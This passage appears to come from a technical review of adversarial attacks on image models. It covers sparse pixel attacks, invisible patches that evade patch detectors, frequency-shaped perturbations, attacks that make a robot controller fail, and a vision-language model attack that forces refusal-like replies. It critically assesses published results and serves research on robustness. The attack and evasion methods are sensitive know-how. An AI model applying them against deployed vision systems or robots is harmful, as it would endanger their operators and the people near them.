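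4. Move $p$ and $s$ part of the way towards these two arrays. The moves get smaller over time, and the algorithm shortens a move further if it doesn't improve the loss.

Each new $p$ and $s$ is an average of arrays that satisfy the limits, so it also satisfies them and needs no projection. The search usually converges within about 20 rounds.

Imtiaz and colleagues tested SAIF on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each with 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values. The limit $k$ applies to the number of colour values changed, so 100 changes could affect 34 to 100 pixels. The table gives the white-box, untargeted ASR on Inception v3 in percent. The columns differ in the largest change to any colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. A dash marks a combination that Imtiaz and colleagues did not report.

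| Colour values changed ($k$) | Up to 255 steps | Up to 100 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.9 | 0.0 | – |
| 20 | 60.2 | 28.9 | – |
| 50 | 90.1 | 60.3 | – |
| 100 | 100.0 | 90.0 | – |
| 200 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 10.2 |
| 500 | – | – | 52.4 |
| 1,000 | – | – | 89.0 |
| 3,000 | – | – | 100.0 |

SAIF reaches a success rate of about 90% with 50 values changed by up to 255 steps each, 100 values by up to 100 steps, or 1,000 values by up to 10 steps. The number of values varies by a factor of 20, but the maximum total change only varies between 10,000 and 12,750 steps. The true total in the first case is probably lower, since only a value at 0 or 255 can move by 255 steps. The linear model predicts this similarity in totals if the most useful values have similar weights. It also fits the finding of Shirian and colleagues that an attacker with a fixed total change can spread it out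 with little loss of success.

Sparsity doesn't itself raise the success rate. When Imtiaz and colleagues removed the limit on the mask, the attack changed every pixel and succeeded every time in all three columns. The mask is useful because it keeps the photograph recognisable, whereas changes of 100 or 255 steps across the whole image would destroy it. Targeted attacks need more changes than untargeted ones. With changes of up to 10 steps, SAIF needed to alter 3,000 values to reach a targeted ASR of 90.3%, compared with 1,000 for about the same untargeted rate.

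When allowed to change 100 values by any amount, SAIF succeeded on every image, while two older sparse attacks, SparseFool and GreedyFool, succeeded on 32.1% and 35.3%. All three had the same nominal limits, so the gap seems to come from how they search for a perturbation. Some of the baseline results are also odd. With 200 values, SparseFool succeeded on 48.9% of images when each value could move by up to 100 steps but on 32.1% when each could move by up to 255, although the looser limit allows every change the tighter one does. The attack from *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) reached 100% in several targeted tests on Inception v3 and 0% in every test on ResNet-50, which looks more like a fault in the set-up than a property of the network.

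SAIF's count of changed values is also open to question. A mask with 200 entries of 0.5 satisfies a limit of 100, so the formula limits the total change to $k\epsilon$ but not the number of values changed. Imtiaz and colleagues report success rates for at most $k$ changed values, but their published algorithm has no step that trims the mask to $k$ entries. This matters most for their CIFAR-10 result, in which SAIF reportedly fools a VGG-16 on 91.2% of images by changing one colour value out of 3,072. Allowing ten values raises the rate only to about 96%, while SparseFool's rate rises from 10.8% to 63.7%. If successive rounds pick different values and the mask averages them, the "one value" could be several. The totals of about 10,000 steps don't have this problem, because the limit on total change holds either way.

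Scattered changes and patches are two ends of a range, with group-sparse attacks in between. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) was an early example. The attacker divides the image into groups of neighbouring pixels, $G_1$ to $G_n$, and pays a penalty for each group that changes at all. The homotopy paper writes the targeted version as

$$\min_\delta\; L(f(x+\delta),\, t) + \lambda \left|\{i : \|\delta_{G_i}\| \neq 0\}\right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

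where $t$ is the label the attacker wants and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the groups are blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, changing one value in a block costs as much as changing all 768, so the search tends to fill a few blocks and leave the others alone. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lets groups overlap, and its attack can produce changes to single values, whole pixels or larger groups.

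### Adversarial patches

Dutta and Zhang compared their Invisible Adversarial Patch (IAP) with four other patch attacks. One is the original adversarial patch, often called Google Patch, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017. It is universal, meaning one patch works on many images. LaVAN (2018) computes a separate patch for each image. GDPA (2021) uses a generative network to produce the patch and blends it with the image. Masked PGD is ordinary PGD confined to the patch area, and in this comparison it had a budget of 16/255.

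The table gives Dutta and Zhang's white-box results on a ResNet-50. Every attack used an 84-by-84-pixel patch to try to make the classifier label the image as a toaster. The images were 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier originally labeled correctly. The table lists SSIM and LPIPS for the patch area alone and for the whole image. Higher SSIM and lower LPIPS mean a closer match to the original.

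| Attack | ASR (%) | SSIM, patch | SSIM, whole image | LPIPS, patch | LPIPS, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Patch | 99.1 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| LaVAN | 100.0 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| GDPA | 93.7 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Masked PGD | 97.8 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| IAP | 99.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

A whole-image SSIM score depends more on a patch's size than on how visible it is. Google Patch has almost nothing in common with the part of the picture it covers, yet the whole image scores 0.82. The 86% of the image outside the patch is unchanged and scores 1, so the average would be about 0.86 even if the patch scored 0, or slightly less because some SSIM windows straddle the patch's edge. If such a patch covered only 2% of the image, the average would be about 0.98.

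Dutta and Zhang found a similar pattern in a small study of 28 people, all with a background in machine learning. They showed participants pairs of images, one original and one adversarial. Participants could pick either image as the adversarial one or say that both looked clean or both looked adversarial. They correctly picked the adversarial image 94.5% of the time for masked PGD, despite its whole-image SSIM of 0.95, and 4.2% of the time for IAP. The low figure for IAP is impressive because having the original alongside makes the change easier to spot.

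IAP first chooses a place for the patch. It uses Grad-CAM, a method for mapping which parts of an image contribute most to a label, to find where the classifier gets its evidence for the correct label. It then divides the map, $J$, by a sensitivity map, $\text{Sens}$, which is high in smooth areas, where people would notice a change, and low in textured ones. The patch goes where the sum over its area is largest:

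$$(i', j') = \arg\max_{i,j} \sum_{(a,b)\, \in\, \text{patch at } (i,j)} \frac{J(a,b)}{\text{Sens}(a,b)}$$

The patch starts as a copy of the pixels already there. In each round, IAP averages the gradient over the three colour channels, giving $\bar{g}$, and updates the patch with a step size $\eta$:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t - \eta\, \bar{g} \odot \frac{q_t}{\text{Sens}}$$

The red, green and blue values of a pixel all grow or shrink by the same factor, so a pixel of (200, 100, 50) might become (220, 110, 55). This mostly changes the pixel's brightness, not its basic colour. Textured areas change more than smooth ones, and the size of the change has no fixed limit. The search stops when the classifier is 90% confident in the toaster label, or after 1,000 rounds.

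The patch is hard to see mostly because of the update rule. Dutta and Zhang replaced this rule with Adam, a standard optimiser, in an attack on the classifier Swin Transformer Base. The ASR rose from 99.4% to 100%, but SSIM in the patch area fell from 0.97 to 0.13. The loss also penalises visible changes, but this penalty seems to matter little. With its weight set to zero, the ASR was 99.0% and SSIM in the patch area was 0.943, compared with 0.946 at the best weight tested.

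On an undefended model, a conspicuous patch this large has almost no advantage in ASR over an invisible one. The two differ more when a defence tries to detect the patch. Dutta and Zhang made adversarial images on the ResNet-50 and passed them through SAC, which uses a segmentation network to locate patches. The ASR fell to 2.7% for Google Patch, 3.8% for LaVAN, 7.4% for GDPA and 11.6% for masked PGD, but stayed at 100% for IAP. Against Jedi, which detects regions of unusual entropy, the rates were closer, at 46.8% for Google Patch and 78.6% for IAP. The attacks did not take the defences into account, so these figures don't show how well a visible patch could do if designed to evade a particular filter.

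Invisible patches are also harder to use in the physical world, because the attacker has to print them. In a physical test, Dutta and Zhang started from a picture of a sticker instead of the original pixels, and stopped aiming for a particular wrong label. The printed patches had an average success rate of 70% across five images of each of five kinds of object.

### Patches and noise against robot controllers

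Vision-language-action models take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked one such model, OpenVLA, in simulation. The tasks came from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a robot arm does things like put orange juice in a basket. Its four task categories test spatial relations, object recognition, reaching goals and carrying out long sequences of steps.

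The researchers placed one patch in the scene, where it resembled a small object, and another on the robot's arm. They used the model's gradients to optimise both patches to push the robot's movements as far as possible from the correct ones. The noise was random and designed without the model. Gaussian noise changes all values, mostly by small amounts, while salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white. Speckle noise varies with brightness. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot failed, along with the averages that Yan and colleagues report.

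| Perturbation | Optimised? | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the arm | Yes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Patch in the scene | Yes | 64.0 | 66.8 | 77.8 | 94.6 | 75.4 |
| Salt-and-pepper | No | 76.2 | 96.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 84.9 |
| Speckle | No | 33.3 | 87.0 | 45.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Pseudo-random pattern | No | 23.8 | 97.0 | 23.8 | 70.8 | 53.8 |
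| Uniform | No | 28.6 | 90.0 | 21.4 | 66.7 | 51.7 |
| Privacy-style randomisation | No | 14.3 | 66.7 | 85.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Gaussian | No | 21.4 | 86.7 | 19.1 | 66.7 | 48.5 |

(The paper's text gives speckle noise an average of 83.3%, but the four category figures agree with 53.8%.)

Yan and colleagues conclude that small, localised perturbations can be especially destructive. The table doesn't show that patches are generally more effective than noise, because only the patches were optimised. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that optimised noise does far more damage than much larger random noise, so whole-image noise optimised for OpenVLA might also have caused failure every time. A random patch on the arm would have been another useful control, because it might cause many failures just by covering the gripper or looking unfamiliar.

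Comparing the random perturbations with each other is fairer, and the differences are large. Salt-and-pepper noise, the random counterpart of a sparse attack, caused more failures on average than the optimised patch in the scene. That could be because a few extreme pixels disturb the model more than many small changes, but the noise types don't share a norm or budget, so the salt-and-pepper noise may have been stronger.

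The failure rates also include runs that would have failed anyway. Yan and colleagues don't report a failure rate for clean images alongside these results, and they say the model already completes fewer tasks outside the spatial category. On object tasks, the failure rate was at least 66.7% with every type of noise, but some of those failures could have happened without it. The samples also seem small. The noise percentages are consistent with 42 runs in the spatial and goal categories, 30 in the object category and 24 in the long one, so differences of a few points mean little.

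### Placement or total size

The amount of the image an attacker can change clearly affects success. When Dutta and Zhang varied the size of IAP's patch on the Swin Transformer Base, both the ASR and the similarity within the patch went up with its area:

| Share of the image covered | ASR (%) | SSIM, patch | SSIM, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72.2 | 0.64 | 0.992 |
| 4% | 90.7 | 0.78 | 0.991 |
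| 6% | 94.2 | 0.85 | 0.991 |
| 10% | 98.1 | 0.92 | 0.992 |
| 14% | 99.4 | 0.97 | 0.994 |

A larger patch lets the attack spread out its changes, so each pixel needs to change less. But part of the gap in success rates between smaller and larger patches comes from the limit on search rounds. Raising that limit from 1,000 to 3,500 increased the success rate of a patch covering 6% of the image from 94.2% to 98.6%, almost the rate of a patch covering 14%.

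The evidence on placement is weaker. IAP puts its patch on image regions that support the correct label, but its ASR on the ResNet-50 is no higher than LaVAN's, and IAP differs from the other attacks in its update rule as well as its position. After an IAP attack, the strongest point on the Grad-CAM map lay outside the patch in about 70% of images on average, so a patch can change the label without becoming the centre of the classifier's attention. This counts against Brown and colleagues' argument that patches work by drawing that attention. In the robot experiments, the patch on the arm caused more failures than the one in the scene, which would be good evidence that placement matters if the two patches were the same size and equally well optimised.

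Imtiaz and colleagues report that SAIF's changes overlap with the main object more than those of other sparse attacks. Their score divides the number of changes inside a box around the object by the size of the box plus the number of changes outside it. SAIF scored 0.126 and the others 0.006 or less. But an attack that makes few changes will score close to 0 wherever it makes them. If the box covers a quarter of the image, about 22,000 pixels, an attack that makes 2,000 changes, all inside the box, scores only 0.09. The gap could therefore reflect how many values each attack changed. The researchers also noticed by eye that attacks changing the label from one animal to another mostly altered the face, while attacks changing it from an animal to an object mostly altered the body. The best region to change may therefore depend on the label the attacker wants.

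In a white-box attack, an object mask, like the cap on single values, only shrinks the set of allowed perturbations, so any gain in success rate at a given $\epsilon$ must come from an easier search. A mask could improve transfer, since models trained on the same labels presumably respond more similarly to the object than to the background, and a whole-image attack may rely on background changes that only affect the source model. *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* (2024) takes this approach, training a sparse attack to concentrate its changes in regions relevant to the classification.

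A fair test of placement would keep the area, budget and search method the same and move only the mask, for example from the object to the background. Comparing an object mask with the whole image is harder to interpret because the area changes too. If the object fills 30% of the picture and every value inside the mask moves by 16/255, the perturbation has about 55% of the $\ell_2$ length of one that covers the whole image. If the shorter perturbation transferred better, that would be good evidence that placement matters. But if the researcher raises the budget to about 29/255 to make the lengths equal, the larger change to each pixel could explain the gain just as well.

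## Coarse and fine patterns in the perturbation

A mask can select spatial frequencies instead of positions. A pattern has a low spatial frequency if it varies slowly across the image, like a gradual shift from light to dark, and a high one if it varies quickly, like a checkerboard of single pixels. Norms don't measure this difference because they don't depend on how the changes are arranged.

Suppose an attacker changes four neighbouring pixel values by (+8, −8, +8, −8) or by (+8, +8, −8, −8). These two perturbations have the same size under every Lp norm. If a defence then shrinks the image by averaging neighbouring pairs, the fine pattern becomes (0, 0), while the coarse one becomes (+8, −8) and keeps its full strength. But the coarse pattern also averages to zero if it repeats along the row and the pairs start one pixel later, because every pair then contains a +8 and a −8. A perturbation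 that has to survive an unknown filter therefore needs even broader patterns.

### The discrete cosine transform

To control frequency, attackers often use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes a row of $n$ values as a sum of $n$ cosine waves. The waves range from a constant to the fastest alternation the row can hold. The strength of wave $k$ is

$$v_k = c_k \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \delta_j \cos\left(\frac{\pi(2j+1)k}{2n}\right)$$

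where $c_k$ is a constant chosen so that the list of strengths has the same $\ell_2$ length as the original values. The inverse transform adds the waves back together and recovers the row exactly.

For the four pixels, the frequency strengths, from lowest to highest, are (0, 6.1, 0, 14.8) for the fine pattern and (0, 14.8, 0, −6.1) for the coarse one. Both patterns mix two frequencies, but the fine one is strongest at the highest frequency and the coarse one at the lowest nonzero frequency. To keep only low frequencies, the attacker sets the last two strengths to zero and inverts the transform. The coarse pattern becomes about (9.7, 4.0, −4.0, −9.7), keeping 85% of its squared length, while the fine pattern becomes about (4.0, 1.7, −1.7, −4.0), keeping 15%. Two entries of the coarse pattern now exceed the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 in magnitude. A frequency mask can therefore push a perturbation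 over its budget, and clipping it back restores some of the fine detail.

For an image, the software transforms the rows and then the columns of each colour channel. The result is a grid of strengths with the lowest frequencies in one corner, and the attacker multiplies it by a mask $m$ of zeros and ones:

$$\delta_{\text{masked}} = \text{IDCT}\left(m \odot \text{DCT}(\delta)\right)$$

### Low, middle and high frequencies compared

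By 2018 several attacks that favoured smooth perturbations had done well, and one that smoothed its gradients had won a competition. It wasn't clear whether low frequencies were especially effective or whether any restriction would help by leaving the attack fewer directions to search. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, separated the two explanations by keeping the number of frequency components the same and changing which ones the mask allowed.

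The experiments used four kinds of mask, which restricted the perturbation to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. The images were 299 by 299 pixels, and each mask kept n² frequency components, where n was 32, 64, 128 or 256. When n is 128, a mask keeps 18.3% of the components, and the finest wave that the low-frequency mask allows along a row repeats about every 4.7 pixels. The attack, MIM, computed its gradients through the mask, so it optimized the perturbation within the allowed frequencies instead of filtering a finished one.

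The test set was 1,000 ImageNet images from a 2017 competition on attacks and defences. Untargeted attacks had a budget of 16/255 and took either 1 or 10 steps. Targeted attacks had 32/255 and 10 steps. The undefended target was a classifier called NASNet. The defended targets were an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 and four copies of it, each behind an input filter from one of the competition's top four defences:

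- a denoising network
- random resizing and padding
- a set of shears, shifts, zooms and rotations
- median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood

To test transfer, Sharma and colleagues generated perturbations using four sources: one undefended model, three undefended models together, one adversarially trained model, and three adversarially trained models together. Pairing these sources with five defended targets gives 20 source-target pairs.

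The low-frequency mask beat the other three masks in every setting. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and enlarging it, gave the same trends as the low-frequency mask. This rules out the explanation that any restriction of the search would do. (Equal numbers of components don't guarantee equal $\ell_2$ lengths, so some of the gap between masks could still come from size.) Whether low frequencies beat an attack with no mask depended on the target:

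| Setting | Low-frequency MIM compared with unmasked MIM |
|---|---|
| White-box, undefended model | Worse |
| White-box, adversarially trained model | Better with 1 step and in the targeted attack, but not in the untargeted attack with 10 steps |
| Adversarially trained model behind a filter, perturbation made without the filter | Much better in every attack |
| Transfer to defended models | Much better when untargeted; targeted transfer failed either way |
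| Transfer between undefended models | No better |

A frequency mask, like an object mask, only shrinks the set of allowed perturbations, so the white-box gains are evidence that the mask helps the search find effective ones. When the attacks were untargeted and ran for 10 steps, the unmasked one had time to catch up.

Low-frequency perturbations succeeded as often with the competition-winning denoising network in place as without it. For low-frequency perturbations made on adversarially trained sources, Sharma and colleagues also found almost no difference between the success rates on defended models and on the undefended NASNet. Unmasked perturbations lost much of their effect on defended models. The mask's gains against filters and in transfer therefore came from avoiding this loss, rather than from making the attack stronger in general.

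The gain came with more visible perturbations. At 16/255, perturbations from the low-frequency mask were visible when it kept 128 components per side or fewer, although people could still recognise the picture. Sharma and colleagues reported that unmasked perturbations with the same budget were hard to see. An attacker who has to keep the perturbation hidden might therefore need a smaller budget for the coarse pattern, which would reduce its advantage.

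The advantage also disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have only 32 by 32 pixels. Sharma and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network with 10 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. The table gives untargeted success rates in percent.

| Components kept per side | Share of all components | White-box | Transfer from an adversarially trained copy | Transfer from an undefended copy |
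|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no mask) | 100% | 54.6 | 38.1 | 14.4 |
| 24 | 56% | 48.1 | 33.1 | 14.4 |
| 16 | 25% | 46.4 | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| 8 | 6% | 37.0 | 25.4 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 26.5 | 20.0 | 14.0 |

The network mislabels 12.9% of clean images, so if the rates include those mistakes, perturbations from the undefended copy caused almost no additional errors at any frequency. Sharma and colleagues think that such small images contain too narrow a range of frequencies for the mask to matter. But the CIFAR-10 network also had a different kind of adversarial training from the ImageNet network, which could also explain the result.

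### Why the best frequencies depend on the model

Even without a mask, an attack concentrates its perturbation in certain frequencies because it follows the gradient. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that adversarial training makes a network rely more on low frequencies, and that white-box attacks adapt to the frequencies the target is sensitive to. *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) likewise found that perturbations against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lay mainly in the low frequencies. A low-frequency mask therefore adds little to a white-box attack on such a network. In a transfer attack, the perturbation adapts to the source network, so a mask can correct for differences between the source's sensitivities and the target's.

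Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, instead restricted the frequencies in the training images, to test the common belief that adversarial perturbations are essentially a high-frequency phenomenon. Their datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of digits) and a ten-class selection from ImageNet. They trained one classifier on normal images and others on images with either the high or the low frequencies removed. The others also filter their input when in use.

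On CIFAR-10, perturbations made on the normal classifier were spread fairly evenly over all frequencies. Perturbations made on a classifier trained without high frequencies were mostly low-frequency. Bernhard and colleagues then tested transfer with a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255:

- Perturbations made on the normal classifier worked well on classifiers trained only on high frequencies. Accuracy fell to about 10% on CIFAR-10, 20% on SVHN and 50% on the ImageNet selection, almost regardless of how many low frequencies the filter removed.
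- In the opposite direction, transfer got worse as the filter removed more low frequencies.
- Between the normal classifier and those trained on low frequencies, transfer got worse in both directions as the filter removed more high frequencies.

Bernhard and colleagues conclude that an effective perturbation must span a wide range of frequencies. For normal classifiers, this agrees with Sharma and colleagues' finding that a low-frequency mask didn't help transfer between undefended models. Their result is weaker evidence about the perturbation's design than Sharma and colleagues' mask experiment, though, because the source classifier changes along with the frequencies. A classifier trained only on fine detail may be a poor source simply because it has learned to recognise things differently.

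They also tried to build a defence by penalising a classifier when its outputs for an image and a filtered copy differed. A low-frequency version of the penalty raised accuracy under white-box PGD to as much as 41% on SVHN, where most of the useful information is in low frequencies. On CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet selection, the low-frequency and high-frequency versions each left accuracy at zero, but using both together raised it to as much as 12% and 36%, respectively. So there is no single frequency band that a defender can protect, or an attacker can exploit, on every kind of image.

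### Hiding a perturbation and surviving a filter

Like the invisible patch of Dutta and Zhang, the attack that Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) propose in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* avoids smooth areas and hides its changes in busy textures and edges. The attack, SSAH, has two parts. The first, which they call SSA when they use it alone, moves the features the network computes for the image away from those of the original and towards those of the least similar image in the same batch. The second part is a penalty on low-frequency change:

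$$D(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_1$$

Here $\phi$ splits the image into coarse and fine parts with a wavelet transform, discards the fine parts and rebuilds the image. With the simple wavelet that Luo and colleagues used, this replaces every block of 2 by 2 pixels with its average, much as the four-pixel example averaged pairs. In that example, the pattern (+8, −8, +8, −8) would have a penalty of 0 and (+8, +8, −8, −8) a penalty of 32, so the attack shifts toward the fine pattern.

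Luo and colleagues measured the $\ell_2$ length of each perturbation and of its low-frequency part. Dividing the average low-frequency length by the average total length roughly shows how much of each perturbation would survive the 2 by 2 averaging. Only these ratios are safe to compare, because the paper reports a length of 55 for PGD on ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, while the longest perturbation that budget allows on the usual 224 by 224 pixel image is 12.2. The table covers white-box attacks on a ResNet-50. C&W is an older attack that looks for the shortest successful perturbation.

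| Attack | ASR (%) | Length that survives averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.98 | 32 |
| MIM | 99.98 | 43 |
| C&W | 99.27 | 44 |
| SSA, no frequency penalty | 98.56 | 45 |
| SSAH, with frequency penalty | 98.01 | 3 |

The attacks in the last two rows differ only in the penalty, so comparing them isolates the effect of the design. Confining the perturbation to fine detail lowered white-box success by about half a percentage point, and even mild averaging would remove almost all of the resulting perturbation. Random noise would keep about half its length under the same averaging, so the other perturbations in the table are already somewhat finer than noise.

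A good filter has to keep the photograph useful, so it can remove only what people and classifiers don't need. Much of that is fine detail, which is also where an attacker would hide a perturbation. To get past the filter, the attacker has to move the perturbation into the broad shapes that the filter must preserve, where people are more likely to see it. This is less of a problem for the attacker if the budget is small enough to hide even a coarse pattern. An attacker who knows the filter has other options, such as perturbations whose effect changes when the image is resized or compressed.

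High-frequency perturbations sometimes succeed against adversarially trained models. In white-box tests on CIFAR-100, SSAH cut the accuracy of one such network from 74.1% to 4.9%, while C&W left it at 25.0%. Against a stronger defence called TRADES, SSAH only reduced accuracy from 56.9% to 49.2%. C&W, which has no frequency penalty, did about the same (48.5%), so SSAH's weaker result doesn't necessarily show that TRADES protects the high frequencies well.

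SSAH also transferred to some commercial services. Luo and colleagues perturbed 200 ImageNet photographs on a ResNet-152, with a budget of 8/255, and submitted them to three online classifiers. SSAH succeeded on 18.7% of images at Microsoft Azure, 38.0% at Tencent Cloud and 36.6% at Baidu. The best of the three other attacks reached 16.3%, 21.7% and 27.7%. Fine perturbations can therefore transfer, but the test didn't include SSA without the penalty, so the results don't establish that fineness helps. SSAH's higher success rates may well come from attacking features instead of labels.

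Coarse patterns don't survive every filter either. In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) found that purification with a diffusion model, the type of model used in DiffPure, works against distortions from low to high frequencies. Such a model can use what it has learned about natural photographs to remove a smooth blotch that a blur would leave in place.

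### Matching the spectrum of the image

The spectrum of an image, meaning the strength of each frequency, can also reveal an attack. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) examined AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences. AutoAttack's perturbations look randomly placed in the image but leave strong, well-localised signals in the spectrum. Simple classifiers such as logistic regression can learn to detect perturbed images from the spectrum alone. A fixed high-frequency design like SSAH might be detectable in the same way, even if people can't see the perturbation.

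Input-frequency adaptive adversarial perturbation (IFAP) bases the perturbation's spectrum on that of the original image. It applies an envelope across the full range of frequencies, which is meant to make the perturbation strong only at frequencies where the image is strong. The perturbation for a picture of clear sky would then consist mostly of broad, smooth changes, while one for a picture of gravel could contain much more fine detail. According to Doshisha University, its doctoral student Masatomo Yoshida worked on the method, which was published in *IEEE Access* in 2025.

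Matching the spectrum should make detection harder, but it doesn't by itself make a perturbation more effective. Most natural photographs are strongest at low frequencies, so a matched perturbation would probably survive blurring better than one from SSAH. It could still be visible, since a spectrum records how strong each frequency is overall but not where it occurs in the picture. If a photograph is half gravel and half sky, for example, a perturbation with the same amount of fine detail would be hard to see on the gravel but easy to see on the sky.

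### Texture scale in an attack on vision-language models

There is much less evidence on how perturbation frequency affects attacks on models that answer in text. Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, built a universal perturbation by tiling a small texture across the image, using wavelets to control its scale. They combined it with a perturbation of the text prompt, aiming to make the VLM reply "I am sorry" to any question about any image.

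Fang and colleagues varied the scale factor of the texture in an ablation, a test that changes one component at a time. A higher factor means a finer texture. On LLaVA-1.5, the average scores were 0.823 at a factor of 1, 0.850 at 2, 0.872 at 4 and 0.841 at 8. They take this to mean that textures can be too coarse or too fine. The scores measure how similar the model's reply is to "I am sorry", so they are not success rates, and unperturbed inputs already score about 0.42. The peak at 4 was clearest for captioning, while the best factor for general questions about an image was 2.

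The text attack was active throughout the ablation and scored 0.681 in a separate test with no image perturbation, so it is hard to tell how much the texture contributes. The main results also warrant caution because the paper gives the image budget as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another. In 9 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the scores of the three attacks also differ by exactly 0.030 and 0.050 on every task, which is unlikely if they were measured separately. The ablation is at best weak evidence that a medium texture works well.

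### The Gabor-frame attack

All the frequency masks so far have been choices by hand. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, replace the mask with a new rule for measuring a perturbation's size, and let the attack find the best frequencies under that rule. They start from a Gabor frame, a collection of patterns that each consist of a wave inside a window:

$$\psi_{k,p}(j) = e^{2\pi i \beta p j/n}\, g(j - \alpha k)$$

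The window $g$ is a smooth bump, $k$ sets its position and $p$ sets the frequency of the wave. The spacings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how many positions and frequencies the frame contains. Unlike the cosine waves of the DCT, the patterns overlap, and there are more of them than there are pixel values in a row. The new limit is

$$\sum_i d_i\, |\langle \psi_i, \delta\rangle|^2 = \delta^\top M \delta \le \epsilon^2$$

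where $\langle \psi_i, \delta\rangle$ is how strongly pattern $i$ occurs in the perturbation and $d_i$ is its weight. Patterns that overlap heavily with others get lower weights, so that the sum doesn't count the same change many times over. The matrix $M$ contains the patterns and weights in a form that acts directly on pixel values.

The search is a variant of PGD with 20 steps. In each step, the attack multiplies the gradient by the inverse of $M$, which favours changes that the limit counts lightly. If the result exceeds the limit, a projection replaces $\delta$ with

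$$(I + 2\lambda M)^{-1}\,\delta$$

where the software picks $\lambda$ so that the perturbation lands exactly on the limit. Suppose $M$ gives one component of the perturbation a weight of 1 and another a weight of 4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the projection halves the component with the lower weight and cuts the one with the higher weight to a fifth. Ordinary $\ell_2$ projection would shrink both by the same factor.

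Kouni and colleagues compared their attack with AutoAttack and with F-PGD, a version of PGD that works through the Fourier transform, a relative of the DCT. In white-box tests, their attack succeeded almost every time on undefended models and often on defended ones from RobustBench, about as often as AutoAttack. Transfer success rates were very different. The table gives their averages, in percent, over pairs of different source and target models, using the budgets of the two baselines.

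| Dataset and targets | Budget | Gabor attack | AutoAttack | F-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undefended | 4/255 | 74.5 | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 8/255 | 75.4 | 44.0 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet, defended | 4/255 | 63.4 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| ImageNet, defended | 8/255 | 63.5 | 41.6 | 39.7 |
| CIFAR-100, undefended | 8/255 | 96.5 | 90.1 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-100, undefended | 16/255 | 96.9 | 89.6 | 77.6 |
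| CIFAR-100, defended | 8/255 | 85.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR-100, defended | 16/255 | 83.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 |

The gains are large, and Kouni and colleagues attribute them to the frame's structure, which they argue matches sensitivities that different networks share. Before accepting this, one needs to know whether the perturbations were the same size. The baselines had an ordinary $\ell_\infty$ limit, while the Gabor attack had a budget of $\eta\epsilon$, with

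$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi e}}\,\left(\pi n \det M\right)^{1/2n}$$

This factor gives the two sets of allowed perturbations the same volume, but one set may still allow larger pixel changes than the other. For example, a square with sides of 1 and a strip 100 long and 0.01 wide have the same area, but a point in the strip can be much further from the centre.

In the simplest case, where $M$ left its input unchanged, the new limit would be an $\ell_2$ limit of about $0.48\,\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. For one colour channel of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about $108\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 4/255$, a single value could then move across the whole pixel range, whereas an evenly spread perturbation could move each value by only about half of $\epsilon$. The real $M$ stretches the set of allowed perturbations in some directions and squeezes it in others, and the attack is likely to favour the stretched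 directions, where it can make larger changes. Kouni and colleagues don't report the $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ size of the finished perturbations, so readers can't tell from their tables how much of the gain comes from structure and how much from larger changes.

The effect of the budget adds to the doubt. Doubling it raised AutoAttack's transfer rate on undefended ImageNet models by more than 10 points but the Gabor attack's by less than 1. The smaller budget may already have been large enough for the Gabor attack, or 20 steps may have been too few to use the larger one. In the few example images, the Gabor attack has a higher SSIM than the baselines, which is weak evidence against very large changes.

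The experiments also use a simpler frame than the theory suggests. Kouni and colleagues set $\beta$ to 112 for images 224 pixels wide and to 16 for images 32 pixels wide. In both cases the formula allows only two values of $p$, which give a constant and a wave that alternates in sign from one pixel to the next, like (+8, −8, +8, −8), and the window is as wide as the image. Such patterns seem unlikely to pick out the localised edges and textures that Kouni and colleagues credit for the attack's success.

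Neither baseline was a strong choice for transfer, and MIM would have been a more demanding comparison. A researcher could isolate the frame's effect by running the same search with a plain $\ell_2$ limit, scaling the finished perturbations from both attacks to the same length, and checking whether the Gabor attack still transfers better.

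## Changing colour, shape or content instead of adding noise

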